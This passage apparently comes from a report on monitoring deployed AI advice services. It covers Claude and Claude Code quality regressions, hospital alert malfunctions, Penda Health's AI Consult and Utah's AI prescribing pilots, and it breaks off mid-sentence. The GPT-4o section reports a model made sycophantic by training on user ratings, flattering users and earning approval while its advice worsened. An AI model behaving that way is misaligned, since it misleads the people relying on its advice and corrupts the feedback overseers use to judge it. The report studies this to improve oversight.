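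Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because someone has to think of them and because reviewers may become more alert when errors are common. In the physicians' experiment, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If the invented service added ten planted errors a week to 200 real answers, wrong answers would rise from 4% to nearly 9% of the answers reviewers see. Real errors from past audits, with the date and any identifying details removed, make better test cases than invented ones. But these are all errors that somebody once caught, and reviewers are probably less likely to catch the kinds of errors that past audits missed.

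## Case reports of real declines in quality

In the experiments, researchers knew which answers were wrong and asked people to look at them, but in a live service somebody first has to suspect a problem. Case reports describe who suspected it and how long that took. The most detailed recent reports concern the general assistants Claude and ChatGPT and the programming tool Claude Code, none of which is a dedicated advisory service like the invented one. Hospital alerts are closer in purpose because they advise clinicians, but the alerts described here follow fixed rules and do not use a language model.

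### Claude, August to September 2025

Three faults in the systems that run the Claude models overlapped in the late summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error starts sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs |
| Early August | Some users complain of worse answers |
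| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin. One puts stray characters into answers, and the other sometimes makes the model overlook the most likely next word |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share traffic misroutes more requests, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic removes the fault behind the stray characters |
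| 4 September | Anthropic deploys the first fix for the routing error |
| 16 September | The routing fix has reached all of Anthropic's own platforms |

Users noticed the decline first, but Anthropic could not initially distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately identify the cause because the traffic change that day seemed unremarkable.

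The symptoms were confusing because they varied between users. Some saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, others got code with obvious mistakes, and many noticed nothing. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

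Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check answers, and tries each change on a small group of users first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result may still be right. The fault in how Claude chose words was also intermittent. It depended on which other operations ran and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An operator that runs each test question only once on the old and new versions can easily miss such a fault.

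Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported. Almost all the answers in a random audit are unreported, so an operator with similar rules has to arrange access for its reviewers in advance.

#### What a random audit would have needed

Anthropic did not publish Claude's error rate before the routing error or the share of misrouted answers that were wrong. If the earlier error rate was 4% and every misrouted answer was wrong, the rate would have risen to about 4.8% when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and to about 19% in the worst hour. By the sample-size formula, detecting the first rise would take about 4,300 random reviews, and detecting the second would take about 20.

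An audit of 200 answers a week would take more than 21 weeks to reach 4,300 reviews, but the traffic change made the fault worse after less than four weeks. The 20 reviews would all have to come from the worst hour, and the weekly audit includes only about one answer from any given hour.

Real audits would probably have needed more reviews, since some misrouted answers were surely good enough. If only one in four misrouted answers was wrong, detecting the fault at its original size would have taken about 85,000 reviews.

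Server records could greatly reduce the auditing needed. Suppose an operator separately audits short requests that went to the servers meant for long inputs, and half of those answers are wrong. If the operator reviews five answers and raises an alarm when at least two are wrong, the audit has an 81% chance of revealing the problem. But the operator would have to think of grouping answers by server, and an engineer who thought of that might find the routing error without any audit.

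After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added an automatic test for unexpected characters. Such a test can check every answer with very little computation, but it would not detect a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The next spring, users again complained of worse answers, this time because of changes to the Claude Code product. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April 2026.

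| Change | Start | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. As in the previous year, the complaints looked like normal variation at first, and neither evaluations nor staff's own use of the product reproduced the problem.

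Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at the higher setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting but much shorter waits, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually restored the old default. An expert audit could have measured the loss of quality on real tasks, but the operator would still have had to decide whether faster answers were worth that loss.

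The second change contained a bug. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, to save computing costs. Instead, it did so at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits and began to repeat itself. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of software test. An unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. If so, those complaints were also evidence of the fault that was making answers worse.

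The third change added an instruction to the prompt limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

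Anthropic gives no sample size for this evaluation, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The case also shows the limits of a fixed test set. Repeating the original evaluations would have measured performance on the same tasks more precisely, but would not have shown how the instruction affected other kinds of work.

Detecting a rise in the hypothetical service's error rate from 4% to 7% takes about 320 random reviews. Those audits would take more than a week and a half, but the instruction was live for only four days.

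### GPT-4o, April 2025

In the Claude cases, users' complaints were an early sign of declining quality. But users' ratings were misleading before the launch of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users with flattery or agreement at the expense of good advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive response from users.

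The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed its system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the launch began.

#### Why approval can rise as quality falls

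A rating measures whether the user liked an answer. Suppose users of the invented service like 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. At an error rate of 4%, they like 79% of all answers. An update then makes the service warmer and more likely to agree with what users already believe. The error rate rises to 6%, but users now like 85% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so they like 85% of all answers. Testing the update on more users would make the operator more confident in this misleading result.

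Users also usually rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. A claimant who is told they qualify for a benefit may give the answer a thumbs-up weeks before they receive the letter refusing the claim.

Training a model on user ratings can make those ratings less useful for detecting a decline in quality. The GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each seemed beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then relied partly on the same kind of ratings in its A/B test. If training has taught a model to earn approval, a higher approval rate may show only that the training worked. An operator therefore needs some measure of quality that it does not also use for training, such as blind expert ratings.

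An expert audit would have helped only if its written standard covered sycophancy. A reviewer who checks only facts could pass an answer that encourages someone to act on a foolish plan, as long as its factual statements are all correct.

Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers, because experienced testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI does not say how often this happens. If they object to half of all updates, an objection is weak evidence of a fault. An operator can measure how well testers' concerns predict faults by recording them before each launch and comparing them with later audits. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good, and that it will add tests for sycophancy.

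### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used computerised advice for decades. A typical alert follows a written rule, such as suggesting a blood test if a patient takes a certain drug and has not had the test in the past year. When a rule breaks, the number of alerts often changes, so researchers can sometimes reconstruct a fault years later.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, estimated the effects of four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each fault, they calculated how many alerts to expect from the pattern on normal days, allowing for weekends and long-term growth, and compared this with the actual number.

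| Alert | Who noticed | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | A researcher, by chance | More than three years | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Researchers studying old records | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | Users, immediately | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
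| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | Users, almost immediately | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

(The number of patients affected was probably much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.)

The extra alerts that appeared after the upgrade were hard to overlook. For example, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. When an alert was missing, doctors saw nothing to report.

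The amiodarone fault was especially hard to notice. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's code number in the hospital's system, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, and the alert applied only after a year on the drug, so the number of alerts didn't change for the first year. It then declined gradually as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 the alert failed to appear while a researcher was demonstrating the system to colleagues, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

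The lead-test alert stopped working because someone, probably by mistake, added conditions about sex and smoking that no patient could meet. Another undocumented edit later removed them. The researchers discovered the gap only after it had ended, when they looked at graphs of all 201 active alerts.

#### How other hospitals found their faults

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 faults collected from 14 American healthcare organisations. Users reported 37 of them. Staff or researchers found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared, five by reading the reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert, and five through testing. The other four were found in other ways, including during a demonstration.

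These proportions depend on how the researchers searched. They gathered many of the cases by interviewing hospital staff, who could describe only faults they knew about. The researchers also looked for unusual patterns in alert counts, which increased the number of cases in that category.

In one case from the collection, a simple count revealed a fault that no doctor complained about. A hospital sent its scan orders to an outside service for advice on whether they were appropriate. For four days, a connection problem stopped the advice from coming back. An automatic monitor detected that alerts had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

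A language model nearly always gives some answer, so an operator would need to count something more specific than whether it answered. Suppose 1% of the invented service's answers, or 500 a week, normally mention a particular disability benefit. If an outdated page leads the model to omit the benefit, that count could drop to almost nothing within days. Users who have never heard of the benefit cannot complain that it is missing, and a random audit of 200 answers would include only about two that should have mentioned it.

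Counts of this kind reveal changes, but 37 of the 68 faults had been present since the alert's first day, so there was no earlier period of correct operation to compare them with. Similarly, if the invented service has given wrong advice about a benefit since launch, those errors are part of its 4% baseline. The operator can find them by reading answers, but not by testing for a rise in the error rate.

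*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that failed to suggest treatment to some smokers who needed help quitting. The drug varenicline helps people stop smoking, but regulators later approved a nasal spray containing it for dry eyes, and the alert counted the spray as a treatment for smoking. One of the researchers found the fault by chance, after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the rule. Users' comments on alerts they had overridden revealed three of the nine faults in the paper. One doctor had objected to a recommendation for blood monitoring because the patient's drug was in eye drops.

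### Delays and who noticed first

The table compares the cases for which the dates are reasonably clear.

| Case | Type of system | First to notice | Time from start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | General assistant | Users | 30 days to the first fix |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning setting | Coding tool | Users (the small loss was known from tests) | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Coding tool | Users | 15 days |
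| GPT-4o, sycophancy | General assistant | Some expert testers, before launch | About 5 days |
| Extra reminders after an upgrade | Hospital rules | Users | A few days |
| Extra alerts about aspirin | Hospital rules | Users | 19 days |
| Missing lead-test alerts | Hospital rules | Nobody until after it ended | 850 days |
| Missing thyroid-test alerts | Hospital rules | A researcher, by chance | More than three years |

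Part of the difference in detection time comes from how many answers each fault affected. The GPT-4o update reached all of the model's users within two days, and OpenAI recognised the problem over the following weekend. The Claude routing error initially affected fewer than one in 100 requests, and Anthropic did not open an investigation for three weeks. The type of fault mattered even more in the hospitals, where faults that caused unwanted alerts lasted days or weeks, while those that stopped alerts from appearing lasted years.

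Early complaints did not always lead to a quick repair. Users reported the extra aspirin alerts almost at once, but several teams had to work out that an outside drug database had failed after a server restarted. In the Claude routing case, most of the 30 days came after the first complaints. A larger audit at that point might have confirmed that answers had got worse, but it would have had to be very large because only 0.8% of requests were affected. Engineers would also not have learned from it that they should check the routing. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the Claude Code faults.

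### Faults without reports and reports without faults

Companies have the most reason to publish an account of a decline when many customers have already complained, so it is unsurprising that users were often the first to notice the faults in these accounts. For the same reason, the table cannot be used to estimate what share of all declines users notice. Operators also seldom publish a long explanation when users complain but engineers find nothing wrong. OpenAI's notice for an incident opened on 27 October 2026, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, described only a potential issue. A list of such notices would mix real faults with false alarms.

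A systematic search of a service's records can suggest how many faults go unreported. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. An expert looking at graphs picked out 21 unusual patterns. The researchers confirmed four as malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight, and could not determine the cause of the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One was a flu vaccination reminder that staff had forgotten to switch back on for two winters.

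Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year. This estimate is better read as a minimum, because some of the nine unexplained patterns may also have been faults and the method could not detect alerts that had always been wrong.

The researchers also tried control charts on the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 unusual patterns the expert had seen in those alerts, but they also flagged 44 alerts the expert considered normal. Each chart applied four tests, which made false alarms more likely. The comparison treats the expert's judgement as correct, so some of the 44 could have been real faults that the expert missed.

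Doctors' comments revealed far more faults in another hospital system. When doctors dismiss an alert, they can type a reason, which the software stores for audits. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied the 120 rules at Partners HealthCare in Boston that had at least ten such comments. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of the 282 rules in use. Kassakian and colleagues had confirmed 2% of alerts as faulty. Different hospitals and definitions explain some of the gap, since Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if they found even one alert that contradicted its stated logic. Comments can also reveal faults that have never changed the number of alerts.

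Many of the doctors had in effect already reported the faults in their comments, but nobody responsible for the alerts routinely read the comments. A student researcher noticed the angry ones by chance. One alert warned about low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, and correcting it cut warnings from 977 to 474 a week.

How often users commented on a rule's alerts was a poor guide to whether the rule was faulty. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only eight of the top 20 had a problem, compared with about twelve expected in a random selection. Ranking by the share of comments with words or punctuation that showed irritation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a program trained on labelled comments found 17. The word list may do less well elsewhere, since the researchers developed it from the same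 comments. Even so, an operator that can read only some of its user reports would do better to choose them by their wording than to start with the topics that draw the most complaints.

The researchers found nothing wrong with the remaining 45 rules, though each drew at least ten comments. Doctors may use the comment box just to explain a reasonable exception, so this result doesn't show that 45 of every 120 complaints are unfounded.

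Complaints or overrides can also increase when the software has not changed. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of one alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The hospital had just ended universal masking. At the site with most of the overrides, nurses also felt that checking isolation rules was not their job, and many were new. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff. An expert checking each alert against its written rule would have found no rise in errors, although the alert had become much less useful to the people who saw it.

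Close observation tends to uncover more problems. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) found eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The researchers traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and patients' charts. A hospital that watched the same alert less closely might have reported only one or two malfunctions, so the number of published faults is weak evidence of how reliable a system is.

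## Review programmes, surveys of practice and official rules

Case reports describe faults that somebody happened to notice. In a review programme, experts check cases on a schedule, so they can also find faults that nobody has complained about. Their chance of finding these faults depends on what they check and how many cases they see.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to read the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer makes all the decisions. The tool shows a green signal if it finds no problems, a yellow one if it has advice that the officer may open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

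Penda's quality team audited the first version of the tool, which gave feedback only on request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, using a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not assess one case. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers among 99 is compatible with a harmful rate of up to 3%. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically at several points in every visit, and the second version called the model more than 8,000 times a day. At that volume, a 3% rate would mean about 240 harmful answers a day. The audit is also weak evidence of the second version's harmful rate, because that version had different instructions and commented on visits where nobody had asked for help.

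#### The 2025 study

Penda gave the second version to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The paper's tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the AI group where the tables have 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

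A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits, about one in seven. Without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult, they scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

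The physicians rated errors in the clinicians' work, so their ratings do not measure the error rate of AI Consult's advice. If the advice got worse and clinicians ignored it, the ratings would not change.

The sample was large enough for a single comparison but would have been slow to reveal a rising error rate. It included roughly 2,950 visits from the AI group, or 260 a week. With perfect ratings and a known baseline, one week's sample would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in treatment errors from 49% to about 57%. All eleven weeks could have revealed a rise of about 2.3 percentage points.

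Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Despite training and shared reference examples, their agreement on whether an error was present was low, with kappa ranging from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. If physicians make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions, a kappa of 0.22 means each classifies about 74% of visits correctly. A real rise of ten points in treatment errors would then look like a rise of about five, and one week's sample could reliably detect only a real rise of at least about 16 points.

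The researchers also had two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, but their ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult (22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings). Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who used the tool may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well. An operator that relies on an LLM judge could see a similar false improvement as its staff get used to the system.

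#### What clinicians' feedback showed

Clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's 155,450 responses, about 20 times the share that Google's developers rated. The clinicians gave 18,424 thumbs-up and 1,069 thumbs-down, so 5.5% of ratings were negative and 0.7% of all responses received a negative rating.

In the first two weeks, while Penda was revising the tool's instructions, about 13% of ratings were negative. Afterwards the weekly figure stayed between 4% and 7%. The early fall suggests that ratings can reflect a large improvement, although some clinicians may have stopped complaining. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. If clinicians gave the same number of ratings each week, the negative share would usually vary between 4.4% and 6.6% by chance alone. A week at 7% would therefore be worth investigating, but only an expert audit could show whether the advice had got worse.

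Penda also tracked how often clinicians finished a visit without resolving a red alert. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20%. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, and their rate stayed near 40%, so a change in the mix of patients is unlikely to explain the fall. The main change was in how clinicians responded to the advice, but an operator that had treated unresolved alerts as user reports would have concluded that the advice itself had become much better.

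Patients' behaviour could mislead an operator too. Of the patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An operator that treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of bad care would have wrongly concluded that the patients who received only appropriate medicines got worse care.

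#### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*) reports a trial of whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to ask about problems such as unresolved symptoms or emergency care. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled disagreements.

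Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and multiplied the sample by a design effect of 1.5 because each officer saw many patients. With the same design effect and a one-sided test, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to about 3%. That rise would mean 4,000 more failures across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Detecting smaller effects takes far more patients. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000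 patients, or four months of all Penda's visits. Patient outcomes matter most, but they are too slow to serve as an alarm for anything except a severe decline.

The trial also included something closer to an expert audit of the system's answers, in which the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and rated 42 of them (4.2%) as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. If the alerts were selected at random, the 95% Wilson interval is 3.1% to 5.6%. A review of another 1,000 would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 6.7%.

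An audit of red alerts cannot find problems that the tool overlooked. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last signal on treatment was green. Some of these were probably the raters' own mistakes, and others may have been too minor for an alert. An operator also has to audit a sample of green signals to count the real errors that should have triggered an alert.

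Clinicians rejected the red-alert advice in 232 of the 1,000 cases. The panel rated 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 190 of the rejections (82%) concerned advice it had not rated that way. Rejections were therefore a poor measure of how often the tool was wrong.

The panel attributed no serious adverse event to AI Consult. With 4,693 patients in the AI group's analysis, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,560 for the rate of such events. A rate that high would mean about 250 events a year across all Penda's visits. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

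### Prescribing by AI in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI services under temporary exemptions from state law. One of them, Nolla Health, offers an app that prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. It chooses from a list of approved treatments, using photographs of the face and the patient's answers, and does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

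1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

Two other companies in Utah use AI to renew existing prescriptions. A physician checks Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to check Legion's first 250 requests in advance and reviewers to check the next 1,000 afterwards. Monthly random samples follow.

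The table applies the rule of three to these stages, assuming the reviewers find no serious errors. The last column also assumes that they notice only a third of serious errors, as the 20 physicians did in the experiment with AI-drafted messages.

| Stage | Reviews with no serious error | Upper 95% limit, perfect reviewers | Upper 95% limit, reviewers who notice a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3.0% | 9% |
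| Doctronic, first stage for one drug class | 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Nolla, second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Legion, first two stages together | 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

After 100 patients without a serious error, Nolla's system could still be making as many as one for every 33 patients. After 500, it could be making at most one for every 167. These rates may be acceptable for acne cream, where a serious error is unlikely and usually treatable, but they would be alarming for a drug with a narrow safe dose.

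#### When reviews become less frequent

All three programmes check the most cases at the start. This protects the first patients and gives the company a baseline, but the error rate is more likely to rise during the later stages because they last longer.

Nolla states that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Suppose the second stage confirms this, with physicians disagreeing with 20 of 500 prescriptions, or 4%. Detecting a later rise to 8% would take about 400 more reviews by the two-sample formula. A weekly sample of 20 would reach that number in 20 weeks, while a sample of five would take 80 weeks, longer than the whole pilot. The size of the weekly sample therefore matters more for detecting a decline than the 600 earlier reviews. Under Doctronic's 10% rule, the weekly sample shrinks whenever demand falls.

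#### Agreement thresholds

The Utah Department of Commerce sets Legion a pass mark for each stage. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If the state applies each pass mark once, at the end of the stage, binomial probabilities show how strict that mark is.

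| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | less than 1% |
| 3% | 13% | less than 1% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% is more likely to fail the second stage than pass it. A system needs a rate of about 0.5% to pass 97% of the time. A weak system could pass the first stage by luck, but would hardly ever pass both.

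However, a physician's disagreement with a system does not always mean the system was wrong, as the first five months of Doctronic's pilot show. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The system sent the other 28% of cases to a human, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

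The same results can produce very different error rates, depending on how the operator defines an error. If an error is a renewal that neither physician accepted, the rate is 3% of 72%, or about 2% of all cases. If the operator instead counts every objection by the first physician and every overcautious referral, the rate is about 15%, assuming the 31% applies to all referrals.

Under Doctronic's procedure, a second physician can overturn the first physician's objections but does not see the renewals that the first approved, so the 97% is likely to be too favourable. The reviewers also worked for the company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review.

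### Surveys of practice

A few detailed programmes do not show what most operators do. There is little public evidence of this, and some of it measures something narrower than it seems to.

Dolin and colleagues' paper on digital health cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. That review, published by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024, checked whether the public approval summaries of 692 devices included a prospective study for such surveillance. A manufacturer could monitor its product without mentioning it in the summary, or describe a study there and never finish it. The figure is therefore good evidence that the public can rarely see a monitoring plan, but much weaker evidence that 91% of manufacturers have none. Most of the devices also analyse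 medical images or signals, so the result is of little use for judging systems that give advice in words.

Rao, Keller and colleagues' report on monitoring, which NIST published as AI 800-4 in March 2026, covers AI systems more broadly. It draws on workshops with practitioners and published research to describe gaps in methods and knowledge. It helps identify the problems practitioners face, but does not estimate how many operators run expert audits or how large their samples are.

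Dolin and colleagues argue that existing monitoring of clinical AI is too often manual, sporadic and reactive. They want operators to use statistical tests with assumptions stated in advance and explicit limits on false alarms and missed declines. Legion's pass marks show why this would help. A system with a 1% disagreement rate would fail the "more than 99% agreement" mark more than half the time, but an operator has to do the calculation above to discover this.

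A valid test cannot correct a poor standard of judgement. If physicians agree as little as Penda's raters did, the test can keep false alarms about their ratings within its stated limit and still be a poor guide to the quality of the care they rated.

The GOV.UK Chat team scored 1,084 answers by hand in its first pilot, which shows that a public service can review a useful sample. If those answers were selected at random, there were enough of them to detect a rise in the error rate from a known 10% to about 12.3%. The invented service would need more than five weeks to review as many. But a sample from one pilot measures only that period, so the team would have to repeat the exercise to detect a later rise.

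### Official rules

#### Utah's agreements

Utah sets each company's monitoring duties by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to have an effective plan to monitor and reduce risks, and makes it fully responsible for carrying out the plan. The agreement leaves the details to a safety protocol that Nolla proposed, which the parties can change only in writing. Nolla may give state-vetted auditors data without patients' names. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, which gives it a financial reason to find errors early.

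Legion must also report to the state each month on users' complaints, any harm to patients and its rate of agreement with physicians. Officials can then check whether a rise in complaints coincides with a fall in agreement.

These agreements do not settle what federal law requires. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

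#### The FDA

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Like a system of user reports, this misses any harm that nobody connects with the device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release, but it did not set a number of cases to review. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a device, provided that clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

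Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, similarly considered AI Consult outside its remit. So no device regulator required the most thorough expert reviews described in this section, which came from a research project and a clinic's own quality programme.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents, which the provider must generally report to the authorities within 15 days.

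The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many uses until as late as December 2027. An operator therefore needs to check whether the rules cover its type of system and, if so, from what date. Software that helps a public authority decide who is entitled to a benefit is on the Act's high-risk list, but a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules, like the invented service, may not be.

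Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risks but sets no sample size, baseline or limit on detection delay. One provider could submit a plan for experts to audit 20 answers a week, and another a plan for 1,000. If the baseline error rate is known to be 4%, exact binomial calculations give more than ten weeks for the first provider to detect a rise to 8%, and less than two days' worth of reviews for the second. A regulator could tell these plans apart by asking each provider what rise it expects to detect, how soon and with what statistical power.

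## Choosing an audit design under a fixed budget

The invented service's operator can review 200 answers a week, or 10,400 a year. Before choosing which answers to review, it should decide what size of rise in the error rate it needs to detect, because that largely determines how many reviews it needs.

### Setting the targets

The operator starts with its written standard, which could count an answer as wrong if following it would lead a claimant to apply for the wrong benefit, expect the wrong amount, miss a deadline or overlook an exception. Suppose high-harm topics, such as appeal deadlines and repayments, account for a tenth of all questions but 40 of the 50 severe errors in an ordinary week.

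The other targets depend on costs. The calculations below assume the following:

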